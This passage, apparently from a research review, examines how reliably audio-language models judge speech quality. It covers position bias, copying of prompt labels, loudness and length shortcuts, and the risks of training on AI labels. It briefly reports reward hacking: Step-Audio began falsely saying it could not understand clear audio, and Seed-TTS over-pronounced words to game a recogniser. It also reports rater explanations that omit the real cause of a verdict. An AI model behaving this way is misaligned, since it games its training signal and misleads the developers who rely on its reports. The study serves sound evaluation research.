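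In a larger experiment, *Human or Machine?* similarly found that off-the-shelf AI models could not reliably judge whether a speaker was human, so the researchers built a separate model that uses human ratings of specific qualities. The study collected 2,968 human judgments of dialogues between 28 people and nine voice systems. None of the systems passed as human, mainly because of their delivery, emotional expression and persona rather than a failure to understand speech.

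#### A newer judge

The most recent test is *DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,038 scripted scenes in Chinese and English, taken from films, podcasts, interviews and other real recordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash compares a synthetic version of each scene with the original and picks a winner or calls a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and the synthetic version wins only if Gemini picks it both times.

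Hu and colleagues checked a sample of Gemini's verdicts against human ones. A matching verdict scored 1, opposite preferences scored 0, and a tie on one side only scored one half:

| Quality judged | Agreement with single annotators | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Rhythm and fluency | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Expressiveness | 66.0% | 71.9% |
| Natural interaction | 73.1% | 81.6% |
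| Flow of the whole scene | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Immersion | 69.3% | 76.2% |

The half points make these figures higher than ordinary accuracy would be. A judge that always called a tie would score at least 50%. If people called a tie in 30% of cases, that judge would score 65%, about the same as Gemini's agreement with single annotators on the first three qualities. Without knowing how often people called a tie, we can't tell how much better Gemini's verdicts on individual lines are than always calling a tie.

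Agreement was higher for the last three qualities, which concern the whole scene. Many of the systems generate each line separately and join them afterwards, and the breaks may be obvious to both people and Gemini. The consensus figures are higher partly because they leave out cases where no two annotators agreed. Each figure is also based on only 38 to 69 cases, so the 81.6% could easily be off by ten points.

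The lack of a stronger human check matters more because Gemini rated one system's synthetic scenes in Chinese as more immersive than the original recordings. The system, ByteDance's SeedAudio, scored 75.7, where 50 would mean it was as good as the originals. The benchmark's human comparison isn't broken down by system, so it doesn't show whether listeners agreed.

### Results by task

The table below summarizes the main results. Percentages are for choices between two recordings, and decimals are correlations. The last column gives a human result on the same measure where the main comparison includes one. In the first row, it instead gives the limit set by noise in the human averages.

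| Task and study | Level of agreement | AI result | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly words, one neutral voice (Broukhim and colleagues) | Clip | 0.70–0.72 | About 0.90 |
| Words, labels from readers (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair, three options | 56.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | |
| Words, labels from readers (Manakul and colleagues) | System | 0.93 (GPT-4o-Audio) | |
| Naturalness, English (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair | 71.0% (GPT-4o-Audio) | 71.0% |
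| Noisy speech, Mandarin (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair | 74.5% (GPT-4o-Audio) | 78.0% |
| Pronunciation, Thai (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair | 64.0% (GPT-4o-Audio) | 77.5% |
| Naturalness, Chinese and English (Zhang and colleagues) | Pair | 69.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 77.2% (trained judge) | |
| Matching pronunciation (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair | 66.5% (GPT-4o-Audio) | 69.5% |
| Speaking rate (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair | 55.3% (GPT-4o-Audio) | 77.8% |
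| Same speaker or not (Manakul and colleagues) | Pair | 70.0% (GPT-4o-Audio) | 83.0% |
| Following style instructions (Chiang and colleagues) | Clip | 0.64 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
| Expressive responses (Manakul and colleagues) | System | 0.91 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | |
| Responses to spoken instructions (Jiang and colleagues) | Pair | 82.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | |
| Style in role-played dialogue (Chiang and colleagues) | Clip | 0.32 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.25 |
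| Delivery of scripted lines (Hu and colleagues) | Pair, half points for ties | 65–66% single, 66–72% consensus (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | |
| Whole scenes (Hu and colleagues) | Pair, half points for ties | 69–73% single, 76–82% consensus (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | |

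## Do AI raters judge by what a listener would hear?

An AI rater can agree with people without judging the sound as they do. It might judge only the words, which works whenever the better recording also has the better answer. It might copy a label that the developer put in the prompt, or respond to one obvious property such as volume. When two clips are hard to tell apart, it might pick whichever came second. The agreement rates in the last section can't show which of these happened.

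Researchers test this by changing one thing about the comparison and checking whether the verdict changes. Swapping the order of the clips shouldn't change it, but changing a user's tone from angry to sad should, if the task is to pick the reply that suits the user's mood. In a test described earlier, Manakul and colleagues added loud noise, and GPT-4o-Audio kept most of its verdicts. Ties changed most often, with 27% becoming a win for one side.

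### Which clip came first

Manakul and colleagues also gave each model the same pairs of spoken chatbot answers in both orders. GPT-4o-Audio chose the same answer in both orders for 89.8% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 87.4%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash for only 76.6%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose whichever answer came first in 18.3% of pairs, and whichever came second in at most about 5%. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured the first answer, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had no reliable preference for either position.

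Order mattered more when the models had to judge the voice. When GPT-4o-Audio was asked which of two recordings was faster, it chose whichever recording came second in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. That choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on nearly half the pairs was no better than chance. When it judged the naturalness of synthetic English speech, it tended to choose the first recording instead, and this bias grew as the human ratings of the two recordings got closer.

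Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, measure this tendency with a position-lock rate. If a rater compares clips a and b once in the order ab and once in the order ba, then

position-lock rate = share of pairs in which it chooses the same position both times.

Suppose a rater hears 100 pairs of clips, each in both orders. If it picks whichever clip plays first both times in 30 pairs, and whichever plays second both times in another 10, its position-lock rate is 40%. The ideal is 0%. Random guessing gives 50%, so a rate around 50% doesn't by itself show a preference for either position. A rater that ignores the sound and picks the second position 90% of the time has a rate of 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

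Park and colleagues tested six models on four kinds of comparison, with the two clips joined into one recording and a tone between them. The first number in each cell is the position-lock rate and the second is the percentage of correct choices over both orders:

| | Clean or noisy | Angry or neutral | More natural | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 / 98 | 17 / 92 | 42 / 69 | 17 / 88 |
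| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 97 / 51 | 36 / 54 | 76 / 52 | 82 / 51 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 38 / 26 | 27 / 87 | 55 / 58 | 49 / 64 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100 / 50 | 10 / 95 | 87 / 53 | 100 / 50 |
| Voxtral Small | 60 / 60 | 47 / 60 | 87 / 48 | 80 / 51 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash did well on most of these tasks. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the first clip every time, even when one clip was clean and the other had noise as loud as the speech. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-Audio two identical clips, it chose the second 90% of the time. That bias alone would produce a position-lock rate of 82%, the same as its rate on speaker identity.

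One good result doesn't carry over to another task. Audio Flamingo 3 picked the angry clip over the neutral one 95% of the time, so it can compare two clips, but it never let the sound decide which of two clips was cleaner. Consistency isn't enough either. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct chose the same clip in both orders in 62% of the clean-or-noisy pairs, and in those it seems to have picked the noisy clip about nine times in ten. (This assumes that every reply contained a usable verdict.)

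The results also depend on whether the developer supplies the clips as one joined recording or as separate files. With separate files, GPT-Audio's position-lock rate on noise fell from 97% to 61%, but its choices became no more accurate. Park and colleagues' figures show an even larger change for Gemini 3 Flash, although they describe format as mattering only for GPT-Audio. Gemini 3 Flash found the matching speaker 88% of the time with a joined recording but chose the same position every time with separate files. Manakul and colleagues had also found that joining the clips helped GPT-4o-Audio on several tasks, so developers need to test which format works better.

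Models trained specifically to judge speech have the same problem. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) audited six AI raters, including the judge that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise natural speech. In one experiment, that judge chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons where it named a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured the second clip, while two other trained judges, UniSRM and SQ-LLM, leaned towards the first.

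Order also affects people's ratings, as with the listeners who scored second answers slightly higher, but the effect seems to be smaller than in AI raters. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first response by 4.74%, while people favoured the second by 1.76%. The direction of the bias changes with the model, the task and the file format, so a developer can't fix it with a standard correction.

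### Labels in the prompt

Developers often give an AI rater written information along with the recording, or instead of it. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) describes a method in which a text model reads a written summary of the audio. This method agreed with human raters more closely than audio-language models did, and it cost less. Such a summary can include the output of specialised software, such as an emotion recogniser, and the rater may simply repeat that output.

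Park and colleagues tested for this with 240 recordings of actors speaking in one of eight emotions. The summary contained a transcript, some details about the speaker and phrases such as "mean pitch is high." In some conditions it also contained an emotion label from a recogniser that is right 80% of the time. In the most demanding condition, the models had the recording itself and a summary with a deliberately wrong label. The table shows how often each model named the right emotion, where guessing would get 12.5%:

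| | Recording only | Summary, no label | Summary with recogniser's label | Recording and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 29% | 19% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 13% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 14% | 69% | 5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 13% | 80% | 38% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 16% | 80% | 0% |

(GPT-Audio doesn't accept text alone, so GPT-4o took its place in the two middle columns.)

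The third column overstates how well these raters judge emotion, because nearly all of their accuracy came from copying the recogniser's label. Five of the six were exactly as accurate as the recogniser, and the acoustic descriptions barely helped without its label.

When given a recording and a wrong label, five models were right 10% of the time or less, which is worse than guessing. They followed the label even though the recording gave them evidence to reject it. Audio Flamingo 3, the best at recognising emotion from audio, did somewhat better, but its accuracy still fell from 68% to 38%.

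Wrong labels lowered accuracy much less when models had to identify which of four languages the speaker was using. The four models that could identify the language from the recording almost perfectly were right 97% to 100% of the time with a wrong label. Voxtral Small was right 72% of the time and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 64%. Park and colleagues conclude that a model copies the label when it can't work out the answer from the audio.

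This test doesn't show that, because the summary included a transcript, and the models could have rejected the wrong label by reading it. A transcript in French is good evidence that the speaker was speaking French. When given the transcript without the recording, five of the six models were right at least 96% of the time.

A second experiment supports the conclusion better. Park and colleagues replaced the summary with a single wrong label in the prompt, next to the recording. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a wrong language label, and GPT-Audio and both Qwen models did so no more often than chance, but Audio Flamingo 3 repeated up to 89% of the wrong language labels. Voxtral Small gave a usable answer only 10% of the time, so its low rate of copying means little. With emotion labels, copying was common again and depended on where the label appeared. GPT-Audio repeated 45% of the wrong labels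 that came after the question and 99% of those in a hint about scoring.

Park and colleagues didn't test the ratings in *Hearing Between the Lines*, so their work doesn't show that those ratings come from copying. It does show that if an AI rater agrees more closely with people after being given a summary, that isn't evidence that it is listening better. If the summary contains something close to the answer, the researcher needs to know how accurate that part is by itself.

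### More words

The audio models that Manakul and colleagues tested also preferred longer answers. In pairs that people had rated as ties, where one answer was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer, every model chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. The prompt told the models to ignore length, but it also told them to call a tie only as a last resort, which pushed them to pick a winner between equal answers. Text models show a similar preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI raters, text models that named a winner where people saw a tie picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

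People share most of this preference for longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* measured a length bias of 17.3% in AI raters and 12.9% in people, and the listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study also gave longer answers higher scores. Some of this preference may be justified, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

Huo and colleagues tried to find out whether AI raters respond to the extra time or the extra words. They used 149 pairs of sentences from a collection of simplified Wikipedia text, and had the same synthetic voice read both versions. One short version was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide," and the original took 16 words to say the same thing. The raters had to judge the quality of the speech, so the wording shouldn't have mattered much. Five of the six raters could compare two clips, and these are their average preferences, with a tie counted as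 half:

| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Short version padded with silence, against short version | 41% |
| Short version spoken twice, against short version | 46% |
| Fuller version, against short version | 71% |
| Fuller version, against short version padded to the same length | 70% |

The raters preferred more varied wording, but running longer or repeating the same words didn't help a clip. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely reduced its preference for the fuller version, from 70.1% to 69.5%.

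Huo and colleagues also asked 15 native or near-native English speakers to compare a sample of the clips. The listeners preferred the fuller version 54.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46.4% to 62.7%, so they may have had no preference. Most of the AI raters chose the fuller version at rates well above that range, and UniSRM chose it 84.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' trained judge chose it 57.0% of the time, which is compatible with the listeners' result. That judge was trained to judge only naturalness, while the others judged overall quality, which may be why the wording affected its choices less.

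The text given to an AI rater can affect its judgement as much as the recording does. Zhang and colleagues' reward model takes both a recording and the text that the speaker was supposed to say. When Huo and colleagues supplied one version of the sentence as that text, the model favoured the fuller recording 70.5% of the time, compared with only 26.2% when they supplied another version.

### Louder and happier voices

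An acoustic shortcut, as Huo and colleagues define it, is the use of an easily detected sound property as evidence of quality when it is irrelevant or when the rater gives it more weight than listeners do. They looked for shortcuts by changing one property of a recording at a time and comparing the AI raters' preferences with those of the 15 listeners:

| Preferred clip | AI raters' average (range) | Listeners (95% interval) |
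|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 dB, over the original level | 57.8% (54.1–61.6) | 61.2% (54.8–67.1) |
| Fuller wording, over short wording | 70.7% (57.0–84.6) | 54.7% (46.4–62.7) |
| Happy delivery, over neutral | 53.1% (47.0–59.8) | 40.7% (32.6–48.8) |
| Sad delivery, over neutral | 40.3% (32.8–55.5) | 21.7% (12.9–32.0) |

The AI raters judged between 80 and 200 pairs in each test, but the listeners judged only 12 to 18 of those pairs, so small differences between the two columns aren't meaningful. The differences for wording, happy speech and sad speech are larger, at least 12 points each.

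#### Loudness

Listeners and AI raters both preferred the louder clip by similar margins, so the AI raters would pass a test that measured only agreement with people.

The preference is still a problem because the two clips were the same recording. Raising the level by 6 dB doubles the amplitude of the sound wave and changes nothing else, and anyone can do it with a volume control. A developer therefore learns nothing about the voice from a label that favors the louder clip. Human raters can also favor the louder clip, so comparing the AI rater with them would hide the error.

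If two speech systems are equally good but one is 6 dB louder, these raters would give the louder one about 58% of the wins. In the invented example used earlier to explain rankings, a bias of six points was enough to put the worse system first. A speech model trained on these raters' judgments could also raise its score by getting louder.

The evidence covers only a narrow range of volume. The original clips were fairly quiet, 7 dB below the level Huo and colleagues used for their emotional recordings, so the louder version was close to that level. At higher volumes, raters might stop preferring louder clips or start preferring quieter ones. With a 3 dB increase, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference was statistically significant.

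#### Emotion

For the emotional recordings, ten actors each read the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Listeners and AI raters both marked down sad speech, but the penalty was weaker in the AI raters, and UniSRM slightly preferred the sad version.

Among the AI raters, UniSRM, SQ-LLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly preferred happy speech to the neutral version, and the other two had no clear preference. Listeners tended to prefer the neutral version. The interval for their preference excludes 50%, but a separate test in the same paper found that the preference was not quite significant.

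Neither group's preference is a good general rule. The listeners judged naturalness and quality in isolated sentences, most of which gave the speaker no reason to sound happy or sad. A voice assistant responding to bad news should presumably not sound cheerful, and a rater that treats a sad tone as a defect would penalise the right delivery.

Zhang and colleagues' trained judge scored two recordings of the same actor reading "One two three, where is your breakfast." It gave the neutral version 9 out of 10 and the sad version 2, and described the sad one as "highly artificial and robotic." The judge detected real differences, such as slower speech and more pauses, but treated them as faults in a synthetic voice.

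The models' measured preferences for happy or sad speech also depend on averaging across the two clip orders to cancel out position effects, which were large in these comparisons. UniSRM's preference for a clip changed by about 80 percentage points between the two orders, and the two Gemini models' preferences changed by 61 and 68 points.

#### Single scores hide the problem

The shortcuts mostly disappeared when the raters scored clips separately instead of comparing them, but largely because the scores were too coarse to show them. SQ-LLM gave the louder and quieter clips identical scores, but chose the louder one 59.1% of the time when it compared them. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's score stayed the same in 86% of cases, but the padded clip won only 6.9% of direct comparisons. The silence mostly didn't affect the other raters' comparisons.

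Manakul and colleagues found that direct comparison was much more accurate than separate scoring. The two results are consistent, because a rater that can detect small differences in quality will also detect small differences unrelated to quality.

#### Properties that made no clear difference

Huo and colleagues found no significant preference among the AI raters for male or female voices, or for North American or British accents. The raters built on Alibaba's Qwen models also didn't favour speech from Qwen3-TTS, which belongs to the same family.

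These results are reassuring but limited. The synthetic clips used ten reference speakers, and the audit covered only English. The audit can't show how the raters would treat Indian or Nigerian accents, or second-language speakers. The test of family preference covered only Qwen. Gemini's ratings did differ significantly between TTS systems, which could be a bias or a correct judgment that some systems sounded better.

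### Do the explanations help?

Most of these raters explain their verdicts in writing, so a developer might expect the explanation to reveal any shortcut the rater took. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for words naming the change they had made, such as "loud," "volume" or "quiet" for the loudness test.

The clips in that test differed only in volume, and with UniSRM as the judge, the louder clip won about 15 percentage points more often than it lost. Accurate explanations would therefore have mentioned volume at least about 15% of the time. Words like "loud" and "volume" never appeared in UniSRM's explanations, and fewer than 1% referred to level or decibels. Every explanation contained general terms such as "prosody," "naturalness" or "quality," but any that credited the winner with better prosody could not have been right, since only the volume differed.

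The raters rarely named the other changes either. They mentioned length in at most 3% of the wording comparisons that Huo and colleagues searched, and they seldom identified the emotion in the emotional recordings. They mentioned repetition more often when everything in a clip was said twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 27.9% of its explanations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.7%, but even then the clip with the repetition often didn't lose.

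A word search can miss cases where a rater noticed a change, because the rater might describe it in words that weren't on the list or use a property without naming it. Huo and colleagues therefore claim only that the visible explanations don't identify what changed the verdict. That still makes the explanations unreliable for a developer trying to find out why raters keep preferring one voice. The researchers suggest training future raters on explanations that point to a particular word, pause or change in volume.

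### When only the voice changes

The tests so far mostly measure whether AI raters respond to things they should ignore. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) instead tests whether they respond to paralinguistic evidence, which they should use.

The researchers took 189 things a user might say to a voice assistant and made two synthetic recordings of each, with the same words spoken in different emotions, such as anger and sadness. They also wrote and recorded two replies, one suited to each emotion. The AI rater was given one of the user recordings and both replies, and had to pick the more appropriate reply. It then did the same with the other user recording.

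A rater that ignores the voice will choose the same reply both times and be right exactly once, so it will score 50%. The researchers also ran an easier version in which the rater heard both recordings of the user together and had to match each to its reply. These are the results for four of the 11 models, with and without an instruction to judge only by tone of voice:

| | One recording | One recording, told to use tone | Both recordings | Both recordings, told to use tone |
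|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0% | 47.1% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best results, but without the instruction the user's voice hardly affected its choice. At 55.2%, changing the voice moved its verdict in the right direction in only about 10 more pairs per hundred than in the wrong direction. With the instruction, the difference rose to about 31. GPT-4o and the open models stayed close to guessing even when they were given the audio of both versions.

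The results with both recordings show that the Gemini models can detect the difference between, for example, an angry and a sad user. But nobody using an AI rater would have a second recording of the same user saying the same words in another mood, so the first two columns are closer to actual use.

People did better overall. Five students each judged 50 of the single-recording items and scored between 62% and 100%. The lowest scores came from non-native English speakers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3%, about the same as the weakest students. The range is only a rough guide because so few people took part, but it shows that the task is possible.

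#### Why the raters failed

Miller and colleagues gave each model two easier questions about the same items. In the first, the model had to choose which of two emotions the user was expressing. In the second, it was given the emotion in writing and had to choose the reply that suited it. A model that can answer both should be able to do the full task.

GPT-4o often failed to recognise the emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, answered both easier questions correctly but still chose the wrong reply on 26% of the items, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 19%. Some of this is luck, because every question had only two options and guessing throughout would produce the same pattern on 12.5% of items. Still, the Gemini models seem to have skills that they don't reliably use unless prompted to, which would also explain why the instruction to use tone helped.

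#### Longer conversations

The researchers then built 500 pairs of longer conversations, about ten turns each. In both versions of a pair, the user says the same words and the assistant fails the user in two ways. The versions differ only in when the user starts to sound upset, and the right reply addresses whatever upset the user.

No model scored above 54.5% when judging a single version, even when instructed to track when the user's mood changed. Five students scored between 88% and 92%, which is the clearest gap between people and AI raters in these audits.

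Most of the recordings were synthetic, so the models might have struggled with the voices rather than with the task. Miller and colleagues checked this by repeating the shorter test with human actors, and each model's pattern of successes and failures was very similar.

#### How does this fit with the better results?

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark of responses to spoken instructions, and it scored speaking styles about as well as one person in Chiang and colleagues' study. In those tests, the rater knew what style to listen for or could often also use the words. In Miller and colleagues' test, the rater had to notice the user's mood without help and could not use the transcript to choose between the replies.

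An AI rater could therefore be useful for checking whether a voice whispers when told to, but nearly useless for checking whether an assistant responded to a user's frustration. Newer models may do better. The most recent Gemini model in the three 2026 audits is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose documentation dates from February 2026, and Miller and colleagues didn't test it.

### Checks before using an AI rater

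Ordinary software can remove two of these shortcuts before the clips reach the AI rater. Huo and colleagues recommend setting all clips to the same loudness and trimming silence from the beginning and end, unless the rater is supposed to judge volume or silence.

They also recommend presenting every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. If the rater chooses a different clip each time, the developer can call it a tie or discard the pair. Based on Park and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash on naturalness, single verdicts on 100 pairs would give about 69 right labels and 31 wrong ones. Keeping only the pairs with the same winner in both orders would leave 58, with about 48 right and 10 wrong. A larger share of the labels would be right, but the developer would lose 42 pairs, probably including many of the close ones. Human ratings of the two clips in these pairs differed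 by at least a point on a five-point scale, so closer pairs would leave even fewer usable labels. A rater that always picks the clip in the same position would leave none.

A few test pairs with an obvious answer or no right answer help to find AI raters that don't judge by sound early on. Pairs of identical clips show which position a model tends to choose, and a clean clip paired with a noisy one shows whether it can compare sound. Park and colleagues advise running these checks with the same task and file format as the real comparisons, because results from one task or format don't transfer to another.

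If the prompt includes a label or a reference, the developer can replace it with a wrong one in a small sample and see whether the verdict changes to match. The simplest remedy is to leave out any label that the rater is supposed to infer. For judgments about tone, Miller and colleagues' method also works on a small scale. The developer records the same words in two moods, keeps the replies the same, and counts how often the verdict changes in the right direction.

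Software can't decide whether a preference for richer wording or a happy voice is a mistake. Human listeners have to, but it doesn't take many of them to catch a large mismatch. Huo and colleagues used 449 human judgments across all four comparisons, which would cost about $125 at the 28 cents per judgment that Zhang and colleagues estimated for labelling short clips.

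## What can go wrong when AI labels replace human ones in training?

Some mistakes will get past those checks and into the training data. The harm they do depends on whether they are biased in one direction. As with rankings of speech systems, collecting more labels can average out random mistakes but not a consistent bias.

### Random mistakes

Suppose listeners choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and an AI rater gives the opposite label with probability ε, regardless of what the answers are like. A then wins in

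(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

of the AI's labels. As long as ε is below 0.5, this is above one half whenever p is, so the better answer remains the likelier winner even if the AI flips 40% of the labels.

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, A scored 2, B scored 1, and A won 73% of the time. If the AI flips 20% of the labels, A's share falls to 64%, and a reward model fitted to these labels puts A ahead by 0.57 points instead of 1. The order is still right, but establishing it with the same confidence takes about three times as many labels. The flips also cap A's fitted lead at 1.39 points, because A would win only 80% of the labels even if every listener chose it.

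### Mistakes that lean one way

A biased rater also responds to something other than quality. Let b measure that property, such as loudness or wordiness, and let β be the undue weight that the rater gives it. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r_A − r_B + β(b_A − b_B)])).

The AI labels reflect only the sum of quality (r) and bias (βb), so the reward model learns r + βb, and its quality score includes the bias.

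Huo and colleagues' wording test gives a rough idea of how large AI raters' bias toward fuller wording can be. The AI raters chose the recording with fuller wording 70.7% of the time, while listeners chose it 54.7% of the time. In Bradley–Terry scores, the fuller version leads by 0.88 with the AI raters and 0.19 with the listeners. The bias is the difference, about 0.69, which means the AI raters' odds of choosing the fuller version were about twice the listeners'. Because there were so few listeners, the true bias could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 1.03.

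Now suppose listeners prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, which is a lead of 0.41. The bias turns this into a lead of 0.29 for the longer answer, and the AI raters choose it 57% of the time. Listeners would have to prefer the shorter answer by more than two to one before the AI raters agreed with them. (Huo and colleagues asked about the sound of single sentences, so the bias could be larger or smaller for full answers.)

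Training can exaggerate a small bias like this. If λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the speech model close to the original, the highest-scoring compromise is

odds of the longer answer after training = odds before training × exp(its lead / λ).

If the model starts by giving the two answers equally often and λ is 0.2, training on the AI labels raises the longer answer's share from 50% to 81%, even though that answer wins only 57% of those labels. Listeners preferred the shorter answer, and training on their labels would raise its share to 88%.

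A real speech model has far more than two answers to choose from, so training can also find unusual ones that score well. Broukhim and colleagues describe two cases in their systematic review. During training, a version of the voice assistant Step-Audio began asking users to repeat themselves, or saying it couldn't understand clear audio. Its developers added these replies to the next round of data as losing examples. Seed-TTS, a text-to-speech system trained partly to reduce a speech recogniser's errors, slowed down and over-pronounced its words, which made it sound less natural.

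This can happen even with human labels, since Step-Audio's developers used both human and AI ratings. Repeated training can also make a model worse with other kinds of labels. The review describes SpeechAlign, which labelled pairs according to how they were constructed and trained a speech model on them in several rounds. The model improved for three rounds and got worse in the fourth.

### A voice assistant trained on AI labels

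Wu and colleagues used AI labels to train Moshi, a voice model from the research lab Kyutai that can listen and speak at the same time. They built their preference pairs from transcripts of real conversations, and a text model, Mistral Large 2, scored Moshi's replies from 0 to 4.

When a reply scored badly, Mistral usually wrote a better one, and TTS software read it aloud in Moshi's voice. The new reply became the winner of the pair and Moshi's original the loser. If Moshi's reply was sensible but interrupted the user, the winner could be the same reply, delayed until the user had finished.

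After direct preference optimization on 93,490 of these pairs, Moshi's average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose from 36.1% to 39.2%. Its average on two safety tests rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. The researchers also trained separate versions on particular kinds of fault:

| Training pairs | Question answering | Safety | Amount of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
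| Faulty content only (30,045) | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only (16,177) | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Late or missing replies only (72,223) | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Final mixture (93,490) | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The content pairs depended most on Mistral's judgment and helped least, raising the question answering score by 0.6 points and lowering the safety score by 3.2. The pairs about late or missing replies raised both scores substantially. Preferring a sensible reply to silence is an easy judgment, and ordinary code can detect silence. However, there were more than twice as many pairs about late or missing replies as content pairs, which may partly explain the difference.

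The last column counts the words Moshi says before it has produced 20 padding tokens, which fill the gaps where it has no new word to say. Wu and colleagues treat higher numbers as a sign of longer and faster speech. Some increase was welcome because the original Moshi often failed to reply, but much of it was unnecessary. When training kept the model closer to the original, the count rose only to 34.5 instead of 51.4, while question answering was one point lower, at 38.2%, and safety was slightly higher, at 79.3%.

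#### Labels that never involved listening

The language model Mistral judged the spoken replies without access to their audio. Moshi generates text alongside its audio, and Wu and colleagues got their best question-answering results by training only on the text. When they applied the same labels to the audio as well, the question-answering score fell to 35.3% and the safety score to 69.9%, both slightly worse than before preference training.

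The winning replies may not have been better recordings. Training on the audio may also have rewarded traces of TTS software, because that software had produced most of the new replies while Moshi had produced the losing ones.

The labels also transferred imperfectly to a second version of Moshi with a different voice. Safety improved by 11 points, but the amount of speech rose from 19.3 to 91.3. A speech recogniser's word error rate on this version's speech rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, possibly because its pronunciation got worse. With the original voice, the error rate fell slightly.

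People held about four hours of conversations with the original Moshi and four with the trained one, and other people rated the transcripts. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In conversations of 90 seconds or more, it was still more engaging, but there were trade-offs with coherence and relevance. Wu and colleagues point out that most of their preference pairs correct only the first bad reply in a conversation, so the training may not have prepared the model for what comes later.

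The transcripts included timestamps, so the raters could notice a long pause or an interruption, but they couldn't hear whether a voice sounded rushed or bored. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may give too little weight to how the speech sounds. When they talked to the models, they noticed problems that their automatic measures had missed, such as noises during silences.

This is good evidence that AI labels can improve what a voice assistant says and when it says it, but it is no evidence that they can improve how the assistant sounds.

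### Reward models built on human ratings

*GSRM*, from Meta, deals directly with how speech sounds, but its naturalness labels came from people. Meta collected about 31,000 expert ratings of synthetic dialogues for training, with an average of 6.8 people rating each recording. The raters scored expressiveness, intonation, pacing and other qualities, as well as how human the recording sounded overall.

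GPT-4o explained why the human scores made sense, using written descriptions of each recording's pitch, loudness and timing. The reward model learned to produce both the explanations and the scores. A group of AI agents also labelled transcripts for content, such as whether a reply took account of the conversation.

The researchers then used the reward model to train a voice assistant on 9,200 spoken prompts. Five people compared each of the trained model's test responses with one from the original model:

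| Quality | Trained model won | Original won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| Tone | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Intonation | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Pacing | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The reward model produced these large improvements even though it was fairly inaccurate. On recordings from a system it wasn't trained on, its scores had a correlation of only 0.465 with people's, compared with 0.532 between two random halves of the human raters. This fits the arithmetic for random errors, because a noisy score can still guide training well if its errors aren't biased in one direction.

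An off-the-shelf AI rater would probably have produced much worse labels. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five rated examples and asked it to score the same kinds of recording, its scores correlated with human ratings at −0.05 on one test set and 0.14 on the other. The human comparisons covered only how the speech sounded, so they don't show whether the AI labels for content helped.

In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge both content and delivery. They simulated 30,000 exchanges between a user and a chatbot, with several replies to the same user: one with the wrong content, one with suitable content in an unsuitable voice, and one that gets both right. In one scenario, the user asks for an introduction to US history in a happy tone and the chatbot replies angrily. Human experts scored each exchange from 1 to 5.

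The model learned by producing several scores for the same exchange and getting a larger reward for those closer to the experts' score g. For a score of p, the reward was

10 × exp(−(p − g)² / (2σ²)),

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. If σ were 1, an exact match would earn 10 points, a miss by one would earn 6.1, and a miss by two only 1.4.

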